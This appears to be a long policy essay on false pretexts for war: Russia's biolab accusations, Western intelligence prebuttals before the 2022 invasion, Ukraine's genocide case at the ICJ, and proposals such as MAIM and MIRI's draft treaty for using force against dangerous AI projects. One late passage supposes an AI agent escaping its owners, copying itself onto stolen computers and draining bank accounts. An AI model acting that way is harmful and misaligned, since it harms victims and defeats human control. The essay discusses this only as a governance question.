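### What an independent check would have needed

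In the 1990s, negotiators tried to add a way to verify compliance to the Convention. Their draft protocol of 2001 would have required members to declare relevant laboratories every year, accept visits and submit to an investigation when another member accused them. The United States rejected it, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose commercial and military secrets. If the protocol had come into force, an independent body could have examined Russia's complaint, or Ukraine could have pointed to earlier visits. Russia and China called for new talks on a protocol in their statement of February 2022, and they had a good case on this narrow point.

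Some international lawyers have looked for a remedy in Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, which requires parties to a dispute to abstain from voting on Council decisions under Chapter VI, including decisions to investigate. On this argument, the United States and Russia should both have abstained on 2 November. The draft would still have failed, with one vote in favour. The rule would matter if nine members wanted to investigate a permanent member, because that member could not veto the inquiry. But the Council has seldom applied the rule since its early years, and nobody has settled who decides which states are parties to a dispute. States negotiating the Convention had unsuccessfully proposed that the permanent members give up their veto over investigations.

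The UN has one mechanism that bypasses the Council. Any member state may ask the Secretary-General to investigate an alleged use of chemical or biological weapons, and the Secretary-General can then send a team from a list of experts and laboratories nominated by governments. The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to do this in 1987. The team that confirmed the use of sarin near Damascus in August 2013 worked under this mechanism, after taking five months to get into Syria. In her speech, Heimerback argued that Russia's conduct showed why the mechanism should stay independent and free from the veto.

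However, the mechanism covers only the use of weapons, and Russia was alleging that Ukraine and the United States had developed them. A team would also have needed Ukraine's permission to enter, even for laboratories under Russian occupation. The Trench recalls that in 1988 UN investigators could not travel to Halabja, the Iraqi Kurdish town that Saddam's forces had gassed, even though Iran controlled much of the region. Evidence from the occupied parts of Ukraine would also have been open to challenge, because Russian soldiers had been through the laboratories first and a court would ask what they had taken away or brought with them. Ukraine had repeatedly asked Russia where the biological materials from those laboratories were, without receiving an answer.

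### The case for an investigation anyway

Britain, France and the United States refused an investigation for several reasons. Britain said that Russia's evidence did not justify one and that a further inquiry would waste the Council's time. The Americans and others feared that an investigation would make ordinary health cooperation look sinister, and several countries in Africa and Asia depend on such cooperation. Western diplomats also suggested that Russia would never accept an answer it disliked. They were thinking of Syria, where Russia had dismissed the findings of international chemical weapons inspectors.

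China's ambassador, Geng Shuang, argued that Russia's questions remained unanswered and that a "fair and transparent investigation" could settle them. China had its own interest in the draft, which would have set a precedent for giving China a seat on future commissions, including any that investigated China. But Ghana, which did not have that motive, also said that only independent and impartial investigations could establish the facts. Refusing an investigation also meant that Russia could keep telling audiences its opponents had blocked an inquiry.

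I doubt that an inquiry would have silenced Russia, which kept making accusations about Georgia's laboratory after Georgia opened it in 2018. But it might have helped governments such as Ghana's and Gabon's, which had no way to judge the translated documents. Inspectors in Iraq persuaded most of the Security Council, though not Washington. The commission that Russia proposed could not have done this, because its members would have been the same governments that already disagreed. Russia's critics could have proposed an independent commission instead. They may have thought that impossible during a war, and it would have delayed matters for months or longer.

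The treaty's members held their review conference in Geneva that December. The conference's final document did not mention the allegations, but the members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, including on compliance and verification. The group scheduled its ninth session for August 2026, almost four years after the complaint, and the treaty still had no inspectors.

### An American endorsement of sorts

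In March 2022, Tulsi Gabbard, a former Democratic congresswoman, raised alarms about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and critics accused her of repeating Russian propaganda. Trump later made her director of national intelligence. On 12 June 2026 she announced that the United States had funded more than 120 biological laboratories in over 30 countries, including Ukraine. In ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026), she accused unnamed "powerful people" of hiding the laboratories and said that some had done risky research on making pathogens more dangerous. Macias (2026) reported for Fox News, in *Gabbard says declassified biolab records validate concerns previously dismissed as misinformation*, that she considered the records a vindication.

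Neither the announcement nor the slides published with it accused Ukraine or the United States of making weapons. The slides count "over 40" laboratories in Ukraine, fewer than the 46 facilities in the Pentagon's fact sheet, and cite the embassy's public website. They list Ebola and Marburg among the pathogens involved, although Ukraine has no known laboratory at the highest level of containment, which those viruses require. They also describe payments to a Ukrainian scientist to study the genome of bird flu, which is different from making the virus more dangerous. In its fact sheet, the Pentagon denies that the programme has sponsored any research to make viruses more dangerous.

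Pandora Report noted that none of the material came from a finished intelligence assessment and that one document was a draft memo with comments in the margins. It also reported that the last two slides came straight from a Russian briefing, as the pro-Trump activist Laura Loomer had pointed out. DisinfoWatch's *Tulsi Gabbard biolab report feeds Russian state anti Ukraine media narratives* noted that the first slide itself includes an intelligence warning that Russian information campaigns would continue to target a veterinary institute in Kharkiv.

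Gabbard had a point about some of the denials. People who said there were no "US biolabs" in Ukraine, without adding the word "weapons", were denying something the Pentagon had announced. There was also reason to worry about pathogens in a war zone. According to her release, American agencies had warned that Russia might attack or seize one of the laboratories. But she presented spending that was already public as a secret, and this gave Russia a new source to quote.

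Russia used Gabbard's material in October 2026, after she had left office. Konstantin Vorontsov, a Russian foreign ministry official, told the disarmament committee of the UN General Assembly that weapons components had been developed near Russia's borders and that the work might still be going on. He cited Gabbard's figures as support, according to Life.ru's *МИД России потребовал от США объяснить деятельность биолабораторий на Украине*, a Russian news report. According to *Русија* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Србија, he also said that the United States had explicitly labelled the Odesa laboratory a "biological weapons store". The closest wording in Gabbard's slides is "Storage of BW Pathogens from Soviet Era", where BW stands for biological weapons or warfare. If that was his source, he misrepresented an old collection of microbes, which the American programme existed to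 secure, as an American arsenal.

### Who had the evidence, and what the claim cost

Ukraine ran the laboratories and the Pentagon had the contracts, but Russia had captured documents and, for a time, some of the buildings. Its troops held Kherson from early March until 11 November 2022, so Russian specialists could have spent eight months examining a laboratory that the Pentagon had equipped. The evidence Nebenzia presented to the Council from the region was a set of containers that he said could spray biological agents. If the occupying army had found a weapons programme, Russia would presumably have had more to show. The American government published the Iraq Survey Group's failure to find weapons, but Russia published nothing comparable about the Ukrainian laboratories.

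No outside body had both the access and the authority to check Russia's claims. Diplomats in Geneva reviewed Russia's papers in a few days, and most of those who gave an opinion rejected the claims. A visit to the laboratories might have taken some weeks, but governments would first have had to create a team, agree on its rules and find a safe way into a country at war.

Russia had already invaded Ukraine when it made its case about the laboratories. Before invading Iraq, the United States and Britain at least had to explain to the Security Council why they could not give inspectors more time. Russia asked for an inquiry eight months after its invasion and did not offer to stop fighting while it took place.

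It is hard to say how much the Russian officials believed without their files, and no defector or leaked memorandum has yet shown who knew what. Putin and Patrushev have distrusted American intentions for decades and may well have suspected the laboratories. But their government had taken part in the cooperation programme, and it brought the same papers back to the Council after most of the governments that took a position had rejected them. At the least it inflated the threat, and it probably fabricated parts of the case. In December 2024 Ukraine's security service killed Kirillov, who had presented many of the briefings, by blowing up a scooter outside his Moscow apartment building.

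Russia lost very little by making the claim beyond the vote and some credibility in Geneva. The sanctions against it were a response to the invasion and would have followed anyway. The Convention has no penalty for a baseless complaint, and Lentzos warned that nothing prevents Russia from asking for more meetings and inquiries.

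## 2022–2026: publishing intelligence early and going to court over a false claim

Russia made most of its accusations about laboratories after it invaded Ukraine. Before the invasion, it accused Ukraine of committing genocide against the Russian-speaking people of the Donbas, the eastern region where Moscow-backed separatists had fought the Ukrainian army since 2014. In January and February 2022, the United States and Britain tried to check Russia's grounds for war by publishing intelligence about the pretexts they expected it to stage. Ukraine tried a second check two days after the invasion, when it sued Russia over the genocide charge at the International Court of Justice in The Hague, the UN court that hears cases between states.

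### The charge of genocide

At a press conference with the German chancellor on 15 February 2022, Vladimir Putin called what was happening in the Donbas genocide. On 21 February he said that almost four million people faced it, and recognised two separatist territories as independent states. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 2 February 2024* (2024) records that, in his speech announcing the invasion, he said its purpose was to protect these people.

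The Genocide Convention of 1948 defines genocide as killing or certain other acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, to which Russia and Ukraine both belong, had kept several hundred unarmed monitors in Ukraine since 2014 with Russia's agreement, although the Donbas separatists often blocked their patrols. The UN human rights office counted about 3,400 civilian deaths in the Donbas conflict from 2014 to 2021, 25 of them in 2021. The total includes the 298 people on a Malaysian airliner that a Russian-made missile shot down. Both sides had shelled inhabited areas, so Putin had real suffering to cite. But the yearly toll had fallen steeply since 2014, which is hard to reconcile with a campaign to destroy four million people.

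### What Washington and London published

American officials first tried to persuade their allies in private, according to *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a US Army War College study. In November 2021 Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, briefed NATO's ambassadors on a possible Russian invasion of Ukraine. French and German officials doubted that Russia had enough troops to occupy the country, and others thought the build-up was an exercise or a bluff. They asked for more proof, but American agencies would not show them everything.

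Several of President Joe Biden's advisers had also been in government in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea with soldiers in unmarked uniforms. This time they wanted to describe Russia's pretexts before Russia could use them. Officials sent the intelligence agencies material they hoped to release, and the agencies decided what could be released without exposing sources. In the first release, on 3 December 2021, officials deliberately leaked satellite photographs to the *Washington Post*, along with an estimate that Russia might attack with 175,000 troops. The main public warnings followed in the new year.

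| Date in 2022 | What officials said | Evidence they published | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January | Russia had sent operatives to stage an attack on Russian speakers in eastern Ukraine | None | Staged incidents appeared from 18 February, but nobody has publicly tied them to these operatives |
| 20 and 22 January | Russia was recruiting Ukrainian politicians to run the country after an invasion. Britain named Yevhen Murayev, a former member of parliament, as a possible leader | Names only | Murayev denied it, and Russian troops never took Kyiv |
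| 3 February | Russia planned a faked video of a Ukrainian atrocity, with corpses and with actors playing mourners | None | No such video is known to have appeared |
| 11 February | The invasion could begin any day | Satellite pictures of the troops were already public | Russia invaded on 24 February |

The warning about the faked video led to an argument at the State Department. Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked the department's spokesman, Ned Price, for the evidence. Price replied that his own statement was the declassified information. Lee said he remembered "WMDs in Iraq" and the 2021 assurances that Kabul would not fall to the Taliban. Price suggested that people who doubted the American and British governments could find solace in what the Russians were saying. This was a poor answer, because Lee was right to ask for evidence, as Congress should have done in August 1964.

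On the day of the invasion, Biden said his government had been transparent with the world. Just Security's *Ukraine and the New Politics of Faux Transparency* disputes this. Officials sometimes published satellite pictures to support claims about troops, but never published evidence for claims about staged pretexts. They had a reason, since a recording or a draft script might have helped Moscow find the leak. Many spies thought that even statements without evidence gave away too much. *Operation Overshare* (Harper's, 2022) quotes Douglas London, a former CIA officer, who warned that adversaries would adapt.

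On 17 February Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, addressed the UN Security Council, where Colin Powell had presented the case against Iraq in 2003. He acknowledged that some people remembered intelligence that had turned out to be wrong. He said Russia might invent a terrorist bombing or a mass grave, stage a drone strike on civilians, or carry out a fake or even real chemical attack. It might then call the event genocide, hold theatrical emergency meetings and attack, with Kyiv among the targets.

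Powell had shown plenty of photographs and recordings. Blinken showed none, but anyone could test his predictions within days by watching the news, while only inspectors could test Powell's claims. If Blinken was wrong, the United States would look foolish and the false alarm would hurt Ukraine's economy. Powell was arguing for an invasion, so a mistake in his case could help start a war.

### The last week in the Donbas

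Shelling increased sharply on 17 February, when a shell hit a kindergarten in the government-held town of Stanytsia Luhanska. The next day the leaders of the two separatist territories released videos announcing that they were evacuating civilians to Russia because, they said, Ukraine was about to attack. Metadata stored in the video files showed that both men had recorded them on 16 February.

Bellingcat, a group that investigates conflicts using public pictures and data, examined other footage from that week. One film supposedly showed saboteurs attacking chlorine tanks on 18 February, but its makers had created the file ten days earlier and had apparently added explosion sounds from a 2010 YouTube video of a Finnish military exercise. On 22 February separatist media showed a burnt-out car and the bodies of people they said a Ukrainian roadside bomb had killed. One skull had the kind of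 cut that pathologists make during an autopsy, which suggests somebody had put a corpse in the car.

Putin's televised meeting with his Security Council on 21 February also resembled Blinken's forecast. Russian television presented it as live, but officials' watches showed that it had taken place hours earlier.

The fakes closely matched the general warnings, and people outside government exposed several of them before the invasion began. The specific warning of 3 February remains unconfirmed. Russia may have dropped the video once the plan was public, the intelligence may have been wrong, or it may have concerned an idea that nobody meant to carry out. Governments that disclose intelligence in advance will often have this difficulty, because preventing a staged event also removes the best proof that someone had planned it.

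### What early disclosure achieved

Advance disclosure did not stop the invasion. Biden had ruled out sending American troops to fight for Ukraine, and Jones argues that Putin expected a quick victory and sanctions that Russia could survive, so exposure alone was not enough to deter him. Disclosure may have delayed the attack, as Blinken believed. A paper from an Israeli research institute, INSS (2022), also lists disruption and delay among its effects. The evidence for a delay is weak. American agencies first expected the attack around 16 or 17 February and later around 22 February, but Putin may have been waiting for the Beijing Winter Olympics to end on 20 February.

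The effect on allies is easier to see. After about a month of briefings, the doubters still disagreed with the forecast but agreed that NATO should plan in case it was right. *Open Secrets*, from Stanford University's security centre, CISAC, credits the disclosures with helping Washington rally its allies and coordinate sanctions quickly. The invasion would have united NATO to some extent anyway, so it is hard to say how much credit the disclosures deserve. Huminski (2023) judges that the campaign left Putin's plans unchanged but undercut his stated cause for war, which seems fair.

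Some allies remained unconvinced until the bombing started. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv for talks that morning, and France's chief of military intelligence lost his post within weeks. Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026), a reconstruction based on more than 100 interviews, calls the warning a spectacular success but also describes several failures. American and British agencies underestimated Ukraine's army and expected Kyiv to fall within days.

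The warnings had an economic cost for Ukraine. President Volodymyr Zelensky asked Western leaders in January not to spread panic, and later told the *Washington Post* that warning the public would have cost the economy $7 billion a month. Many newspapers had reported 16 February as the likely invasion date, and Russian officials mocked the Americans when no invasion came that day. *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, noted the danger of crying wolf.

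Chaudoin and Lim found that, in countries not firmly aligned with either the West or its adversaries, accusations against Russia persuaded some citizens and produced a backlash among others. In their model, people trust an accuser more when the accusation fits what they already believe, and less when it does not. A correct warning from Washington might therefore do little in a country that distrusts Washington. In two survey experiments, one on the day of the invasion and one two years later, some false Russian justifications reduced support for sanctions and for military aid to Ukraine, and highly emotional claims were the most likely to have this effect.

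Russia gave an advance warning of its own on 23 October 2022, when its defence minister telephoned several Western counterparts to say that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. The American, British and French governments rejected the claim and said it could be a pretext for escalation. Ukraine invited the International Atomic Energy Agency to check. Inspectors visited three sites and reported on 3 November that they had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity.

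That check took eleven days in a country at war. Ukraine wanted it, and the agency already had inspectors, agreed procedures and a record of Ukraine's nuclear material. No such body existed to invite to the biological laboratories.

### Ukraine's case under the Genocide Convention

The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, either in general or through a particular treaty. Russia has never accepted it in general, so Ukraine could not sue over a breach of the UN Charter's ban on force. But both countries had joined the Genocide Convention, and Article IX of that treaty lets parties bring disputes about its "interpretation, application or fulfilment" to the Court.

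Ukraine's lawyers therefore built their case on Putin's words. Article I of the Genocide Convention obliges states to prevent and punish genocide, and Russia had claimed to be doing so by force. The lawyers argued that since there was no genocide, the Convention gave Russia no right to act, and Russia had abused it by invoking it falsely. They asked the judges to declare that Ukraine had not committed genocide and that Russia could not lawfully invade, or recognise the separatist territories, on the basis of a false claim.

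Russia did not attend the hearing on 7 March 2022. It said in a written paper that it had acted in self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter and had not relied on the Convention.

On 16 March, eighteen days after Ukraine filed its case, the Court voted 13 to 2 to order Russia to suspend its military operations immediately. The Russian and Chinese judges voted against. The Court can make a provisional order like this before deciding whether it has jurisdiction, if the applicant's case looks plausible and the harm is urgent. The judges said they had no evidence to support Russia's allegation. They also doubted that the Convention allows a state to use force on another's territory to stop an alleged genocide.

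Such orders are binding, but the Court cannot enforce them. A Kremlin spokesman rejected this one the next day, and Russia could veto any attempt by the Security Council to enforce it.

### Why the Court could examine the accusation but not the war

On 2 February 2024, the Court ruled on Russia's formal objections to its jurisdiction. The judges separated two questions: whether Ukraine had committed genocide in the Donbas, and whether Russia's conduct had violated the Convention.

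The judges agreed to decide whether there was credible evidence of genocide by Ukraine. Russia had objected that a state cannot ask a court to declare that it has kept its own obligations. The judges answered that Article IX allows "any of the parties to the dispute" to bring a case and does not rule out requests for such a declaration. They also found that Ukraine had a legal interest in an answer because Russia had used force with the stated aim of stopping the alleged genocide. They voted 15 to 1 on jurisdiction and 13 to 3 on admissibility.

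By 12 votes to 4, the judges refused to decide whether Russia's invasion had violated the Convention. The relevant articles require states to prevent and punish genocide, and Ukraine was not complaining that Russia had failed to do either. The judges reasoned that even if Russia had lied, the lie would not breach those duties. States must carry out their treaties in good faith, but this principle does not create obligations that a treaty lacks. A state that invokes a treaty dishonestly cannot use it to justify its actions, but it has not necessarily broken the treaty, even if those actions are illegal under other law.

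Ukraine also cited the 2007 judgment in Bosnia's case against Serbia, in which the Court said that states preventing genocide must stay within international law. The judges replied that those limits come from other rules, including the rules on force. If the invasion was illegal, Russia had broken those rules. Neither the Convention nor any other agreement cited in the case gave the Court power to rule on them.

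Joan Donoghue, the Court's American president, thought Ukraine had weakened its case by changing its wording. Its first filing had asked whether Russia could lawfully act on a false claim of genocide, but its fuller written argument in July 2022 accused Russia of violating Articles I and IV of the Genocide Convention. She believed the original question was about whether Russia had applied the Convention in good faith, and that the Court could have answered it. She regretted that the judges would now examine only Ukraine's conduct.

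The ruling also removed the basis for the order to suspend the invasion, which Russia had ignored for almost two years.

### Russia's counter-claims

In November 2024 Russia filed counter-claims alleging that Ukraine had itself violated the Genocide Convention, according to the International Court of Justice's *Counter-claims made by the Russian Federation* (2025). Ukraine objected, but on 5 December 2025 the judges admitted eight of the counter-claims by 11 votes to 4 (Ruseishvili and Solomakha, *ICJ's Recent Order in Ukraine v. Russia Genocide Case*, 2026). One reason, quoted in UNITED24 Media's *International Court of Justice Grants Russia's Counterclaim in Genocide Case With Ukraine*, was that Russia would use mostly the same evidence to defend itself and to support its accusation.

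The International Court of Justice (2025) gave Ukraine until 7 December 2026 to reply and Russia until 7 December 2027 to respond, so a final judgment is unlikely before 2028.

The order of December 2025 did not decide whether genocide took place, but the Russian state news agency TASS reported that the Court had in effect recognised Moscow's arguments as valid. In June 2026 the Russian foreign ministry's legal director, Maksim Musikhin, told a forum in St Petersburg that Russia was now effectively the claimant, according to the state agency RIA Novosti. The Ukrainian human rights group Truth Hounds accuses Russia of using its counter-claims as a weapon. But judges who offer to clear an accused state must also be willing to hear the evidence against it, or few people would believe a ruling in its favour.

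Russia will have to prove that Ukraine intended to destroy a group, which is very difficult. Justice in Conflict's *What the ICJ’s ruling means for our understanding of genocide* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Court found for the first time that a state had committed genocide, in the case over Myanmar's treatment of the Rohingya minority. Seven years after that case began, the judges held that an intention to destroy was the only reasonable inference from Myanmar's actions. If Russia's evidence fails the same test, the Court could declare Putin's accusation of February 2022 unfounded, at least six years after he used it to justify the invasion.

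### Whether an AI treaty could help a court

A state falsely accused of losing control of an AI system would probably have no comparable treaty to sue under. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and excludes national defence. Its parties must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, so they cannot use it to take an unwilling opponent to the Court.

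A future treaty could copy Article IX and state expressly that an accused government may ask for a declaration that it has kept its obligations. But if the treaty required governments only to keep AI systems under control, the judges would probably reason, as they did in 2024, that they could decide whether the accused had lost control but not whether the accuser had lied or attacked illegally. To let them judge the accuser, the treaty would need a duty that the accuser could break, such as a ban on using force to enforce the treaty before inspectors had confirmed the danger.

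A treaty's security exception might also let the Court consider the use of force. In 1987 and 1988 the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Gulf, blaming Iran for a missile that hit a tanker and a mine that damaged an American warship. Iran sued under a 1955 treaty of friendship and commerce, which allowed each side to take measures necessary to protect its essential security. In 2003 the Court interpreted that exception using the law on self-defence and ruled, by 14 votes to 2, that the attacks did not qualify. It placed the burden of proof on the United States and found its evidence about the missile and the mine insufficient.

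Iran won no compensation, because the attacks had not disrupted the trade that the treaty protected. Some judges thought the Court had gone beyond its jurisdiction by ruling on self-defence at all.

Any such clause would matter little unless the United States and China accepted it. Both joined the Genocide Convention with reservations to Article IX. When 33 states asked to intervene in Ukraine's case, the Court rejected the American request because of that reservation. In 2018, after Iran sued again under the 1955 treaty, the United States announced that it was ending the treaty.

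Even if the Court had full jurisdiction, a provisional order that took eighteen days, as it did in 2022, would come too late to stop a missile strike on a data centre. It might still influence governments deciding whether to support a longer campaign.

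## 2023–2026: proposals to allow force against dangerous AI projects

A state that bombed a foreign data centre today would have to defend the attack under the UN Charter's ordinary rules on force. Since 2023 several writers on AI risk have argued that governments should be ready to launch such attacks, and in 2025 a group of researchers drafted a treaty that would permit them. They fear artificial superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks, which does not exist yet. They believe it could kill everyone, and if they are right, waiting for proof might be fatal. Condoleezza Rice made a similar argument about Iraq in 2002, when she said she did not want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud.

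### From an airstrike to mutual sabotage

In March 2023 a large group of technologists signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought a pause was far too little. A week later he proposed in *Time* an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exemption for governments or armies. He wrote that the countries enforcing it should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a war between nations less than a breach of the ban.

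Critics accused Yudkowsky of inciting violence. He replied that he meant states enforcing an agreement and that he opposed attacks by individuals. But he thought force was justified if "intelligence says" that a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of chips, and he did not suggest that anyone should check the intelligence.

Two years later, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that force would play a part with or without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect great powers to sabotage any rival project that seems about to produce superintelligence, and the threat of sabotage to deter such projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction,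 the nuclear stalemate in which neither side dares to strike first.

Hendrycks and colleagues give a state two grounds for sabotaging a rival's AI project. The rival might lose control of its AI, which would endanger every country, or it might keep control and use the AI to dominate the others. An accused government therefore cannot clear itself by showing that its system obeys orders, because a powerful and obedient system is also grounds for sabotage. They write that a state should expect to lose its project if "any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk".

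*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of escalation that starts with espionage and moves to covert sabotage, such as corrupting the training data or making chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, physical attacks on them, and wider hostilities. The paper describes physical attacks as probably unnecessary, and notes that training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which helps to hide sabotage. A government that wanted only to slow a rival could use espionage and covert sabotage without ever giving a public reason, so it would not need a pretext unless it escalated to an open attack such as a missile strike.

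To make the standoff less dangerous, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres away from cities, agreeing on what each rung of the escalation ladder means, and using inspections to separate dangerous projects from everyday AI services. They suggest using AI systems as inspectors, which could examine a company's code on site and report only whether the company kept the rules.

### What a rival can see

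The strategy requires governments to know roughly what their rivals are doing. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that they will often be wrong. Satellites and customs records can reveal chips, buildings and electricity use, but not a better algorithm. American officials said they were surprised in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model built with far less hardware than its American competitors used. Governments could also see a threat that does not exist. Arnold imagines China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, and Washington mistaking this for a rush to build superintelligence and sabotaging it. Each side might also attack early because it expected the other to do so.

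Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, make a related objection in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They argue that a nuclear launch is unmistakable and comes from a known place, while AI improves in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. They add that governments regard training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as an outrage, and that MAIM requires both views to change. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney later split the theory into three premises. He estimated a 70 per cent chance that China would believe American superintelligence would leave it powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it would then attack, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 per cent chance that sabotage would delay AI development by at least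 six months.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence. They argue that countries unable to see each other's projects would be tempted to attack even if nobody had written about MAIM, and that agreed escalation ladders and inspections would make mistakes less likely. They propose one red line, a large fleet of AI systems designing their own successors without human researchers. They expect this to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to notice and respond. David Abecassis of MIRI had objected that it might take only days or weeks.

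Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is reasonable about honest mistakes, since MAIM did not create the fear that might cause them. It does less to answer the worry about false claims. They expect opinion to become more accepting of sabotage, until governments can easily justify it at home and abroad. But a government that invented a danger would benefit from the same acceptance. At present it would have to explain why it had attacked a civilian building in a country that had not attacked it, and many governments would initially disbelieve it.

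Their proposed red line would also be hard for outsiders to check, because the evidence would be inside a company's computers, as in a case of lost control. Regular inspections would make it harder to lie about whether the line had been crossed, and MAIM's proponents and critics largely agree on this.

### What the draft treaty permits

Researchers on MIRI's technical governance team worked out the details of Yudkowsky's earlier idea of an enforced ban. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a full draft agreement with notes. They accept that no government is ready to sign it.

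The draft bans training an AI model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform, and requires approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek's model of January 2025 took about four times the upper limit. Owners of more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, must keep them in monitored facilities. A separate article restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence.

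An Executive Council governs the treaty. Its initial members are the United States and China, which may add others. The Council decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. A Coalition Technical Body does the monitoring. Articles X to XII of the draft contain its rules on suspicion and force.

| Rule | What the draft provides | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection (Article X) | On "credible information", inspectors may visit a suspected site. The host must admit them within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year | The Council, by consensus. The accuser and the accused must both approve the inspectors |
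| Complaints (Article XI) | The accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. The Council may then order more monitoring, call for sanctions or recommend force | The Council |
| Protective actions (Article XII) | A member may use sabotage, seizure or military attack against a state or other actor when there is "credible evidence" of work aimed at superintelligence that violates the treaty. Force should be a last resort | The state that acts |
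| Ban on pretexts (Article XII) | No member may use a protective action as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime, extracting resources or pursuing wider military aims. Permanent occupation is forbidden | The state that acts at first, and the Council later |
| Public statement (Article XII) | The state must name its targets and purpose and say when it will stop, at the start "or as soon as security permits" | The state that acts |
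| Review (Article XII) | The Council examines every protective action afterwards | The Council |

The draft does not define "credible evidence" or require the attacking state to show it to anybody beforehand, or even to include it in the public statement. Article II also favours the attacker by requiring everyone to assume that any unauthorised training run above the limits aims at superintelligence. This usefully replaces an argument about intentions, which outsiders can rarely settle, with a factual question about the size of a training run. But a university that carelessly exceeded the limit would have no defence.

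Scher and colleagues spell out the threat of force, which similar treaties usually leave unspoken, because they think a clear threat deters better and explicit rules can limit abuse. They chose deadlines of hours and days, hoping that states would wait for a ruling before attacking. They also concede that no agreement can prevent a state from taking action it considers necessary for its own security.

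### A false accusation under the draft

Suppose the treaty is in force and a small coastal country has joined. The country has one declared data centre with a thousand H100 chips, which runs software for banks and hospitals. One of the two Council members wants a naval base in the country's harbour. That member invents messages about a secret training run, announces that it has intercepted them, and says superintelligence may be weeks away.

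The story is plausible because a thousand H100s running at full speed would reach the banned amount of training in about twelve days, based on the draft's figure for the chip's speed. Satellite photographs would not show that the story is false, because the hospital software also uses a lot of power.

An inspection would probably expose the lie. The other Council member would agree to one, and inspectors would arrive within a day and find bank records and lung scans. But Article XII does not require an inspection before the use of force, so the accuser could bomb the data centre that night and publish a statement the next morning. It also would not have to try sanctions or appeal to the Security Council first, because the draft waives those steps in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". A danger that is only weeks away would seem to qualify, and the accuser makes that estimate itself.

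The ban on pretexts would help most if the accuser then landed troops at the harbour and stayed. Other governments could see the occupation without having to establish what the accuser's leaders had intended. The ban would be hard to apply if the accuser only bombed the building, because a frightened government might later agree to lease the harbour, and the attack would still look like a narrow action against a dangerous data centre.

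The small country could defend itself by inviting inspectors, as Ukraine did in 2022 when Russia accused it of preparing a dirty bomb. The draft allows any member to request an inspection and does not forbid a country to request one of itself. But the Council would have to agree, so the accuser could block an inspection that might expose its lie. The monitoring records would be a better defence. The Technical Body would already have cameras, sensors or staff at the declared site, and the treaty obliges it to share everything it collects with both the United States and China. The other Council member would therefore know that the accusation was false and could say so publicly. To get around these records, a careful liar would claim that the training was taking place in a hidden building, and the country would have to prove that no such building existed.

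The Council would review the attack afterward, but the draft does not require a member to stand aside when the Council examines that member's conduct. Since decisions need consensus, the accuser could probably block a finding against itself, as a permanent member of the Security Council can with its veto. In Article XII, the other members have promised not to regard a "measured" protective action as a provocation or answer it with sanctions. They could argue that this promise does not cover a fraudulent action, but they would have no ruling to support them.

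These rules would work better against an ordinary member. If Brazil falsely accused Uruguay, the United States and China could inspect the site, find against Brazil and call for sanctions. The rules would work worst between the two founders, the United States and China. If the United States accused China, the inspectors could enter only with China's consent, and the United States could block any review of its attack. This case matters most because most of the leading AI developers are in those two countries.

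The draft permits protective actions against a country that never signed, but such a country would have no monitoring records to produce and no right to complain under Article XI. The treaty could not take away that country's rights under the UN Charter. Article 103 of the Charter gives Charter obligations priority over any other agreement, so the attacker would still need a valid claim of self-defence.

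The draft also does not clearly cover an AI system that its owners have already lost control of. Article XII permits force against a state or other actor that is developing or deploying superintelligence, or is about to. But a company's agent might copy itself onto thousands of stolen computers and start emptying bank accounts while the company wants it stopped and nobody is training anything. That system would be dangerous but far from superintelligent, so Article XII would not fit. If the agent started a large training run of its own, an accuser could call it an "other actor" and rely on the presumption in Article II. Otherwise the accuser would have to pretend that the escape was secret development, or rely on Article 51.

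The draft's conditions for ending an attack do not suit an escaped system well either. The attacking state must stop when the activity has ceased or the owners have surrendered their chips, but a government that has lost control of a program may be unable to meet either condition. The draft also lets the attacking state decide for itself whether the threat has ended, so a dishonest one could continue for as long as it liked, since dormant copies might always remain somewhere.

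### Whether a written exception invites pretexts

International lawyers had this argument long before it came up over AI. After NATO bombed Yugoslavia without the Security Council's approval in 1999 to stop atrocities in Kosovo, some lawyers wanted a formal right of humanitarian intervention. The usual objection was that aggressors would abuse it.

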